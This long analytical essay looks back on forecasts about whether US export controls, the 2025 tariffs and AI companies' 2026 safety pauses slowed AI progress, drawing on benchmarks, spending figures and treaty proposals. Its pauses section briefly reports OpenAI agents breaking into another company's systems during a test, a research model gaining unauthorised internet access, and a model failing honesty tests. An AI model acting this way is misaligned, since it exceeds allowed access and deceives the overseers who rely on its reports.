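Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how much China's lag behind America in AI depends on the task. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Kimi K3 came only ten weeks later and rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But in tests on 41 software flaws, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, Kimi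 K3 never gained full control of the program, while the strongest American models did so 20 times on average. This supports Amodei's claim about hacking without contradicting Axios' broader comparison.

It is also hard to tell whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models lag rose from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026, while AISI's fell from between six and 10 months to between four and seven. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a leading company jumps ahead and the others then work out what it did and copy it. A lag measured just before a jump will differ greatly from one measured just after.

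All these lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The follower may need longer than that to reach the leader's present level. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours still expected China to need some months to match it, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*.

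### What a shortage of this size should have done

80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China and leads it by six and a half months in capability. These estimates allow a rough check on how much chips matter. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a country with a sixteenth of the leader's compute has as much as the leader had about 21 months ago. If Chinese developers also had to find all their methods through their own experiments, as in the Whitfill model, they should be about 21 months behind.

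Suppose instead that Chinese developers can copy every method at once and lack only the chips. If methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a 16-fold chip shortage would put them about 12 months behind. The actual gap of six and a half months corresponds to a shortage of only 4.3-fold. So even if they copy every method, they must be making up a further factor of about 3.7 in some other way.

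The estimate is crude because it applies national totals to single models, and companies may devote different shares of their chips to training. But Epoch AI's figures for individual models lead to a similar conclusion. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index less than six months after GPT-5 came out, with about an eleventh of the training compute that Epoch AI guesses OpenAI used. Companies can also waste compute. By the same estimates, xAI used about 120 times as much to train Grok 4 as DeepSeek used for V3.2, and Grok 4 scored one point higher.

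None of this measures the effect of the controls, because nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies would have had without them. 80,000 Hours estimates that the six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. If they could not have afforded more chips anyway, the controls caused none of the gap. If they would have had four times as many chips without the controls, and had still made up the factor of 3.7, they would now be about level with their rivals, and the controls would explain nearly all of the gap. Alibaba's application for 950,000 chips suggests that at least one Chinese company could afford more.

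The figures also lack a baseline from before the controls, which began in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries starts in 2023, so a lag that existed before the controls would look the same in these figures as one the controls caused.

### Compute that the controls did not stop

Chinese developers also lost fewer chips than the rules suggest, because some had bought early. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek owned about 10,000 A100s before the first controls, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The model's reported cost of about $6 million covers only the final training run, not the earlier experiments. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 therefore depended partly on chips from before the controls were tightened. Similarly, data centres that companies had already paid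 for would keep running after a crash.

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China (Business Standard, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Even if he is right, the companies may not have smuggled any chips, because they could rent barred chips in other countries until the November rule.

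Renting probably mattered a good deal. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that chips abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If the new rule removed a quarter of China's compute and growth then continued at fivefold a year, Chinese developers would fall back by about two months. The actual loss may be smaller, since companies can apply for licences and the rule exempts small rentals. But the threshold for that exemption is low, at little more than a third of the number of chips that DeepSeek used for V3.

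The half-year gap arose while developers in China still had old chips, rented chips and perhaps smuggled ones, so it understates the effect a complete ban would have.

### How Chinese developers follow American ones

The remaining factor of 3.7 probably comes from the American models themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways a company with a tenth of a rival's compute might keep up: finding better methods faster, copying the rival's methods, or training on the output of the rival's models.

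Copying can be quick. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth as much compute as o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Much of the help comes from knowing that an approach works, because a company can then put all its effort into it. But copying takes time even when the method is obvious, since a new training run may last three months. American companies can copy too, because they read the discoveries that DeepSeek publishes, including a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute.

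Training on a better model's answers, loosely called distillation, helps the weaker company more. In one test, developers trained Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models on answers from DeepSeek-R1. The models then reached mathematics scores that would otherwise have taken orders of magnitude more training compute, and science scores that would have taken only several times more. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that, averaged over many kinds of task, distillation shrinks a ten-fold compute gap several-fold without closing it, and that reduction is about the size of the missing factor.

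Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's output, a technique called distillation. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (pieces of text, mostly words or parts of words) from Claude, whereas about 4 billion are enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning to another model. Distilled models often do well on the benchmarks their developers aimed at and worse elsewhere. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation is one reason Kimi K3 is weak at hacking.

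ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese AI companies to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind another. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not follow American ones. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it implies that following American companies roughly halves China's lag.

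### What Chinese developers say about chips

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He also thought that Chinese companies needed up to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their methods and data were less efficient. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek admitted that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models and attributed the gap to using less compute in training.

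In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could spend a great deal of compute on research into its next models, while serving customers used up most of Alibaba's. He gave a Chinese company at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has warned that the gap may be widening. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Zhipu delayed releases for lack of chips, and an estimate that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind.

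These people have reasons to blame chips, since that is more comfortable than blaming their own research. But Lin's account is specific, and it matches the earlier argument that a company short of compute will cut experiments before it cuts service to customers.

### Catching up and leading

China's progress partly supports Porter's view. His starting point, o3, scored 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, nine months after o3's release, and Moonshot trained it with far less compute than Epoch AI attributes to GPT-5. The controls did not stop China from reaching the level of AI that Porter thought was a few steps from superintelligence. A shock that reduces only one country's chip supply seems to delay that country by months.

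But Moonshot reached that level after OpenAI had shown how. Porter's claim concerns steps that nobody has taken yet, so there is no finished model to learn from. Epoch AI argues that, of the three routes, only finding new methods faster could put a company with little compute in the lead, and that this route is also the least promising. Companies spend most of their research compute on experiments, and those with the most compute developed the modern language model, the laws that predict gains from scale, and reasoning models. DeepSeek's inventions show that scarcity can encourage companies to find ways to use less compute, but so far they have made good models cheaper to build without producing a better one than the Americans have.

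A worldwide crash would take compute away from the leaders too. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese companies would soon run out of new ones to copy. ChinaTalk's estimate of a 13- or 14-month lag for China on its own would then be a better guide than six or seven months. Even that may be too short, because it assumes that China's supply of chips keeps growing.

The controls have probably changed who builds the best AI more than when it arrives. No Chinese company has led since 2023, so slowing them all down would delay superintelligence only if one of them would otherwise have taken the lead, or if their discoveries had been speeding up American work. Epoch AI thinks the gap between Chinese and American companies is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, given the controls and the difficulty of making more chips in China. It is much less sure about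 later years. DeepSeek has begun moving to Huawei chips, and the Chinese government has kept out most of the H200s that Washington was willing to sell, accepting a worse shortage now in order to build up China's own chipmakers.

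## The tariffs of April 2025 and the eighteen months after them

The export controls have kept chips out of China for years, but the tariffs that President Trump announced on 2 April 2025 threatened the United States, which leads in AI, because they could make its hardware more expensive and frighten the investors who pay for it. *Finance and AI Timelines* suggested that the tariffs might bring on the bear market that would push AI companies towards profit, while Porter expected them to make little difference.

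### The crash and the recovery

Trump's order (reproduced in the White House's *Actions Taken to Deal with the Unusual and Extraordinary Threat*, 2025) put a 10% tariff on imports from almost every country starting on 5 April, and higher rates on those from 57 trading partners starting on 9 April. The rate was 32% for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and 34% for China, on top of an earlier 20%.

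American shares lost more than $6.6 trillion in two days, the largest two-day loss in history. The Nasdaq fell 11% in those two days and entered a bear market. The broader S&P 500 index reached its low on 8 April, 18.9% below its February peak. Investors usually buy government bonds when they sell shares, but this time they soon sold bonds too, which pushed up the government's borrowing costs. On 9 April Trump cut the higher tariff rates to 10% for 90 days for every country except China. The S&P 500 rose 9.5% that day and the Nasdaq 12.2%.

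By 2 May the S&P 500 was back above its 2 April level, and on 27 June it set a record. In August Trump brought back country-specific tariff rates, with many changes. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law he had relied on gave him no power to impose tariffs. But he had other laws to use, and in July 2026 the average tariff was still 12.1%, compared with 2.5% in January 2025. Porter had not expected America to return to its old trade policy, and so far he has been right.

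For a few weeks, the crash made it harder to raise money. Klarna, Chime and StubHub postponed their IPOs. None of them builds frontier AI, and OpenAI happened to have announced a $40 billion funding round two days before the tariffs. A company that needed to raise that much in the second week of April might have had real trouble.

### Why AI hardware escaped

Trump's order exempted semiconductors from the start, but AI chips often enter the country already installed in servers, which count as computers. He closed this gap on 11 April with a memorandum, *Clarification of Exceptions Under Executive Order 14257* (White House, 2025), which extended the definition of "semiconductors" to 20 tariff codes, including those for computers, computer parts and the machines that make chips. The change applied from 5 April, so importers who had already paid the tariff could get refunds.

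The memorandum left some earlier tariffs in place, as the accounting firm EY pointed out. Importers still paid 20% on electronics from China and 25% on goods from Mexico and Canada that did not qualify under the US-Mexico-Canada trade agreement. Qualifying servers from Mexico entered duty-free.

At the end of 2025, the average tariff on AI-related goods was 4.5%, compared with 12.1% on other goods, according to a study by the economist Michael Waugh that Fortune (2026) describes. About 69% of AI-related imports were on at least one exemption list. The American Action Forum, a think tank, puts the average tariff on chips and related components at about 0.7% for the first ten months of 2025. Apricitas' *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom* identifies computers and their parts as the largest exemption of the trade war, covering $34 billion of imports a month.

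American companies therefore kept buying. The Minneapolis Fed counts $379 billion of AI-related imports in 2025, 73% more than in 2023. Imports of goods with little connection to AI rose only 2.5% over the same period, although the two groups had followed almost the same trend until 2024.

In January 2026 Trump did put a 25% tariff on AI chips, under a different law. According to Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232*, it applies only to chips within two narrow bands of performance, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X (Buchwald and Eadicicco, 2026, *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips*). Even these chips are exempt if they are for an American data centre that needs more than 100 megawatts, for research in the United States, or for a startup with revenue below $1 billion. The tariff therefore applies mainly to chips on their way to other countries,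 such as the H200s that Trump offered to China. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that US importers brought in $143.2 billion of processing units in the first half of 2026 and paid almost none of the tariff.

The president can withdraw the data-centre exemption from the semiconductor tariff as easily as he granted it. The government was due to review the exemption by 1 July 2026 but had published nothing by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). Officials were still considering the exemption in October.

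### What a full tariff would have cost

CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), written for the current dispute, estimates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would add 15.6% to the cost of building a data centre. In the same proportion, Taiwan's 32% rate would have added about 20% if there had been no exemptions and it had applied to all the hardware.

A company with a fixed budget would then get a sixth less compute for its money. But compute that grows fivefold a year grows by 20% in about six weeks, so the company would be only six weeks behind its old path. The delay is longer if compute is growing slowly:

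| Tariff | Added cost of a data centre | Delay if compute grows 5-fold a year | Delay if compute grows 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5%, the average at the end of 2025 | At most 4.5% | 10 days | 7 weeks |
| 25% on chips and servers | 15.6% | 5 weeks | 5 months |
| 32% on chips and servers | 20% | 6 weeks | 6.5 months |

Even a full tariff would therefore have delayed AI by much less than the one year that a company would lose if it lost two thirds of its chips. But the table assumes companies keep their budgets unchanged. CCIA, an industry association that wants to keep the exemption, claims the 25% tariff would put about $900 billion of planned American data-centre investment at risk between 2027 and 2031. That figure is probably high, but a tariff could do more damage by discouraging investment than by raising the price of servers.

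### What the companies spent

In early 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend about $320 billion that year on data centres and other equipment. The crash did not make them cut back. Alphabet kept to its plan of $75 billion in April and raised it to $85 billion in July. On 30 April, three weeks after shares hit their low, Meta raised its plan from $60–65 billion to $64–72 billion.

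The four companies spent over $400 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Big Tech's spending spree is about far more than capex* (2026). Kiplinger's figure is $380 billion, but either total is well above what they had planned before the tariffs. They might have spent more without the tariffs. Not all of the increase bought extra compute, and Meta attributed its higher budget partly to rising hardware costs.

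Their spending grew even faster in 2026. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) totals their plans for the year at more than $640 billion as of January and $720–745 billion as of July. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft later cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

In 2025 these companies could still pay for most of their building out of their own income, which protected their plans when their shares fell. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025. In the same quarter of 2026, they spent about $45 billion more than their businesses brought in, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. A crash like that of April 2025 would now hit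 companies that depend on lenders.

### Whether AI companies had to turn to profit

The post predicted the turn to profit within 12 to 18 months, or by October 2026. By then there was no sign that investors had forced any leading AI company to give up frontier research, so the forecast was wrong about the date. But the bear market that was supposed to cause the turn lasted only weeks, and nobody has yet seen how investors would treat AI companies in a long one.

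The author's doubts about *AI 2027* are easier to check. The post lists what the scenario assumed about money in the spring of 2026 and calls its financial side "somewhat unrealistic". The assumptions turned out to be fairly accurate:

| | Assumption for spring 2026, as the post gives it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's valuation | $1 trillion | $852 billion in March 2026 |
| Yearly investment in data centres | $500 billion | Four companies planned over $640 billion of capital spending for 2026 |
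| Yearly revenue | $26 billion | OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025 and $40 billion by August 2026 |

The investment figures aren't exactly comparable, because the four companies' capital spending includes things other than data centres, and other companies build data centres too. Still, investors were willing to pay about as much as the scenario assumed.

They had more reason to pay than the author expected, because revenue grew very quickly. AI companies usually report annualised revenue, which is roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by 12. OpenAI's was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. The Business Times put it above $40 billion in mid-August 2026. At the end of September, Axios cited unnamed sources for a figure close to $70 billion, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about it. Revenue is unlikely to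 have grown that much in under seven weeks, so either the August figure was out of date or the two reports measure different things.

Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a single source quoted by Reuters. The company has not confirmed the figure, but Dario Amodei said that revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter, which means they roughly tripled in three months. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth over a year.

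If the lower figure for OpenAI and the figure for Anthropic are both right, the two companies' combined revenue was running at about $105 billion a year in the summer of 2026. That is substantial, but only a seventh of what the four largest companies planned to spend on equipment that year. It also doesn't show that either company was profitable.

Elifland came closest to describing what happened. He said in reply to Randaly that revenue would grow quickly as a company neared AGI and that investment would continue. The companies also looked for ordinary income. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, as the post's author had suggested it might, but it kept training larger models.

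### Whether building an AI researcher pays

The forecast of a slowdown assumed that customers won't pay for the skills an AI researcher needs, so research and products compete for people and chips. Programming turned out to be the exception, because software companies will pay for a model that can write code, run it and find out why it failed, and much of AI research consists of this work. Anthropic publicly released its programming agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. By the company's account, the agent was bringing in $1 billion a year within six months and over $2.5 billion by February 2026, or about 18% of the company's total of about $14 billion. That share excludes what other companies pay to use Claude in their own programming tools.

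Anthropic's own engineers use the same agent, so each improvement that made Claude more useful to the company's researchers also gave the company something to sell. Anthropic therefore did not have to choose between building a product and building an AI that helps with AI research.

This also weakens the author's view that OpenAI was worth four times as much as Anthropic in April 2025 because of its famous brand. The author had noticed that Claude seemed to be the best model for programming but did not expect this to earn much. By the following summer, if the press reports are right, Anthropic, with its programming tools, was earning more than OpenAI. The comparison is rough, since the two companies may count sales through cloud companies differently.

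The premise still holds for the parts of research that customers don't need. Few businesses would pay for a model that is good at choosing the next experiment in language-model training. If progress came to depend mainly on that kind of judgement, research and products could start competing again.

### How far AI has come since o3

AI progress did not slow in the eighteen months after the tariffs. Three measures allow a direct comparison with o3:

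| Measure | o3, April 2025 | Best result by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon at 50% success | 121 minutes | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 147 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% | 95%, in OpenAI's own table |

METR evaluated Mythos Preview in March 2026, 11 months after o3's release. An eightfold increase in that time means the horizon doubled about every four months. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A correction to its method in March 2026 also lowered the values for some recent models by up to 20%, but even a 20% reduction would change the doubling time by less than a month.

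The Epoch index shows steadier progress. After o3, it rose 20 points in less than 17 months, or about 14.5 points a year. It had been rising at nearly the same rate since 2024, so by this measure the pace of progress barely changed after the tariffs. The index had taken 25 months to rise 21 points from GPT-4 to o3, so AI has advanced about as far since o3 in two thirds of the time.

On some newer tests the improvement was faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with memory-management tools that OpenAI had designed. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI had corrected and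 shortened the set in between, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but errors in the questions can't explain an improvement that large.

These tests all have answers that are easy to check. AI does less well at open-ended research, where someone has to judge whether a result is worth anything. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 two questions from unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

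### Whether those were the few steps

Superintelligence had not arrived by October 2026, but that doesn't refute Porter, because he didn't give a date or say how large a step was. One possible unit is the improvement from o1 to o3, the latest step when he wrote, which was about five points on Epoch's index. AI has since improved by four steps of that size, and most people wouldn't call more than four "a few".

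Porter could fairly reply that he meant bigger steps, such as AI taking over AI research completely. He may still prove right, but then his claim no longer suggests that superintelligence was close in April 2025, because one such step could take years.

His belief that brute scaling is the "dumbest way" to superintelligence has not had a fair test either. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four largest companies spent about $250 billion on equipment in 2024, and their plans for 2026 were nearly three times as large. If a dollar buys 40% more computing each year, and computing's share of the budget stayed the same, they were adding compute almost six times as fast as in 2024.

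Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better methods account for roughly two fifths of the growth in effective compute, but many of those methods came from experiments on the new chips. Both an advocate of delay, who credits the money, and Porter, who credits the ideas, can therefore explain the progress since o3.

A long crash would have helped to separate the two explanations, because it would have taken money away while leaving the ideas and the existing chips in place. The crash of April 2025 was too short for that. Porter was right that it would make little difference, but this was because Alphabet and Meta could afford to keep buying new hardware and the government exempted most of it from the tariffs, not because existing hardware had untapped capabilities.

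## Pauses by AI companies in 2026 and proposals for an enforced halt

A decision to halt AI research is a political shock that blocks technical steps directly, whereas tariffs and export controls can slow research only by making chips scarcer or more expensive. If a company isn't allowed to take the next step, neither rich owners nor unused capability in its chips will help it do so. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their own work for safety reasons, mostly for a few weeks at a time. Many people, including some of the companies' leaders, now want longer delays that bind everyone.

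### What the companies stopped

OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July, when its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Other research and product work continued throughout, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

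Anthropic had similar incidents. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for several weeks in its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August. Anthropic had also frozen all changes to its training environments for about a month in April because it was producing them faster than it could check them.

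OpenAI began another pause on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models, and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training restarted on 1 October, but the company didn't announce this until 23 October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). In late September OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed safety tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026)).

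Anthropic's postponement is the longest and is still in effect. On 30 November its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that no incident prompted the delay.

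| What stopped | How long | State in early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Resumed by 18 August |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| Anthropic's riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
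| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | On hold until January or later |

### What the pauses delayed

OpenAI's two general stops lasted 25 days in total. If each day had delayed all later work by a day, superintelligence would arrive 25 days later, compared with a year later if a company lost two thirds of its chips. The August stop probably caused a delay shorter than the stop itself, since much of the research continued. But OpenAI also had to rebuild its research systems, which it said caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

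The new safeguards may cause a longer delay than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. If all of its research compute needed this monitoring, the company would get a sixth less research out of its chips, and at fivefold yearly growth it would need six weeks to make up the loss. Six weeks is an upper limit, because some research compute doesn't need monitoring.

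The releases that followed are weaker evidence about lost research than they seem. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling the model a "generational leap". But the restarted run was for later versions of Astra, so its delay could not have affected the released model, which was nearly finished.

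The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra mainly affected customers. OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, according to its list of releases. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), so customers waited roughly two to seven weeks longer than planned for a better Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. It is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public that it rates "High" for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, and reached it 19 months after o3's release, despite two pauses and a cancelled launch.

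A company can withhold a model from sale while its researchers keep using it. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*. But Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview in their own work that spring. Holding back a release may still slow research later, because the lost revenue leaves less money for chips.

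Anthropic is now trying a 14-day pause after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During the pause, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. By delaying the use of new models in AI research, the rule could slow the feedback loop that might lead to an intelligence explosion.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of both measures on two milestones. The first was an AI that is as good as the top human researchers and could automate AI research completely. The second was an AI that could do nearly all white-collar work.

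| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

In the model, the six-week hold on pretraining delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or about an hour and a half for each day of the hold. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but a small figure makes sense. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so when pretraining starts, the company can use whatever its researchers have found in the meantime. The waiting period causes a longer delay because it applies to each new model, and the delays add up.

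The estimates are medians with wide ranges. They are also based on the generous assumptions that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A company that decided for itself which models "advance the frontier" would probably wait less often.

### Calls for a slower pace

A July 2026 letter signed by many of Anthropic's employees and some of its senior leaders called for more coordination on pacing, the industry's word for slowing AI so that safety work can keep up. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in August that pacing means giving a company "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

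Amodei (2026) took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now, he wrote, "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company with employee-level access, followed by joint limits among companies in democratic countries and finally an agreement with authoritarian governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace that same day.

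In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that the law require companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei also wants the government to block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on compute but has not proposed any levels, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

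By Lifland's estimates, the proposed wait would delay full automation of AI research by much less than a year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, delaying full automation by one year would require a wait of about 15 months after every model. Blocking dangerous models could add much more delay, but nobody can estimate how much until someone sets the levels at which models would be blocked.

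OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with the limit rising as safety methods improve. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that proof of adequate safeguards would be required before each new threshold. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI's September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

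Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try hard for an international agreement. He does not think researchers are only a year or two away from knowing how to make superintelligence safe. If that takes many years, America cannot pause alone for long enough, because its lead over China is far shorter.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Common Dreams, the bill would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a new cabinet-level agency. After the November elections, Sanders called on the new Democratic majority to pause advanced AI. The bill is still a long way from becoming law.

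### A treaty that limits research as well as compute

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Lifland cites it as one possible model for a deal. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate was used to train GPT-4. Anyone who owns AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them where inspectors can monitor their use. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

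The proposed halt includes research because a limit on compute becomes less effective as methods improve. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. If methods became ten times more efficient, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in six months. Research could also undermine inspection, for example by finding ways to train one model on many small groups of chips in different places.

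How fast a cap wears off depends on the yearly gain from better methods, which earlier estimates put anywhere from 9% to tenfold. The time to a tenfold gain is the logarithm of 10 divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until the cap allows the effect of ten times more compute |
|---|---|
| 9% | 27 years |
| 2.1-fold | 3.1 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years |
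| 10-fold | 1 year |
| 60-fold | Under 7 months |

No estimate of past progress is as high as 60-fold a year. Methods would have to improve nearly four times as fast as they do at a threefold yearly gain, which might happen if AI took over most of the research. Governments could lower the cap in response, but even at a threefold yearly gain they would have to cut it tenfold about every two years, and they would soon be trying to police ordinary computers.

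These times assume that methods keep improving as before, but a cap on the size of training runs could slow that improvement. It would end the gains that Gundlach and colleagues traced to ever larger computers. But companies could still run as many small experiments as their chips allowed, and as they got more chips each year, methods that work at small scale might improve as fast as ever.

Lifland prefers a cap on the total compute that companies spend on AI research, which would also limit the experiments. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, methods would then improve more and more slowly. Starting from a threefold yearly gain, and with λ at 1, a tenfold gain would take 8.9 years at their estimate of λ/β and 4.1 years at the higher estimate of 1.89, compared with 2.1 years if the threefold yearly gain continued.

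AI systems that do research could undo much of this slowdown. If they replaced human researchers completely, and labour made up two thirds of research effort, the same gain would take 3.4 years or 1.8 years. The second figure is less than the gain would have taken with no slowdown. A cap on research compute therefore works best if it takes effect before AI can do the research, and it would work better still if it counted the chips that run these AI systems.

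Porter believes that existing models have large untapped capabilities, which gives the drafters another reason to worry. If he is right, people could make these models much more capable without another large training run, and a treaty that limited only training would not cover such improvements.

### Defection, catching up and verification

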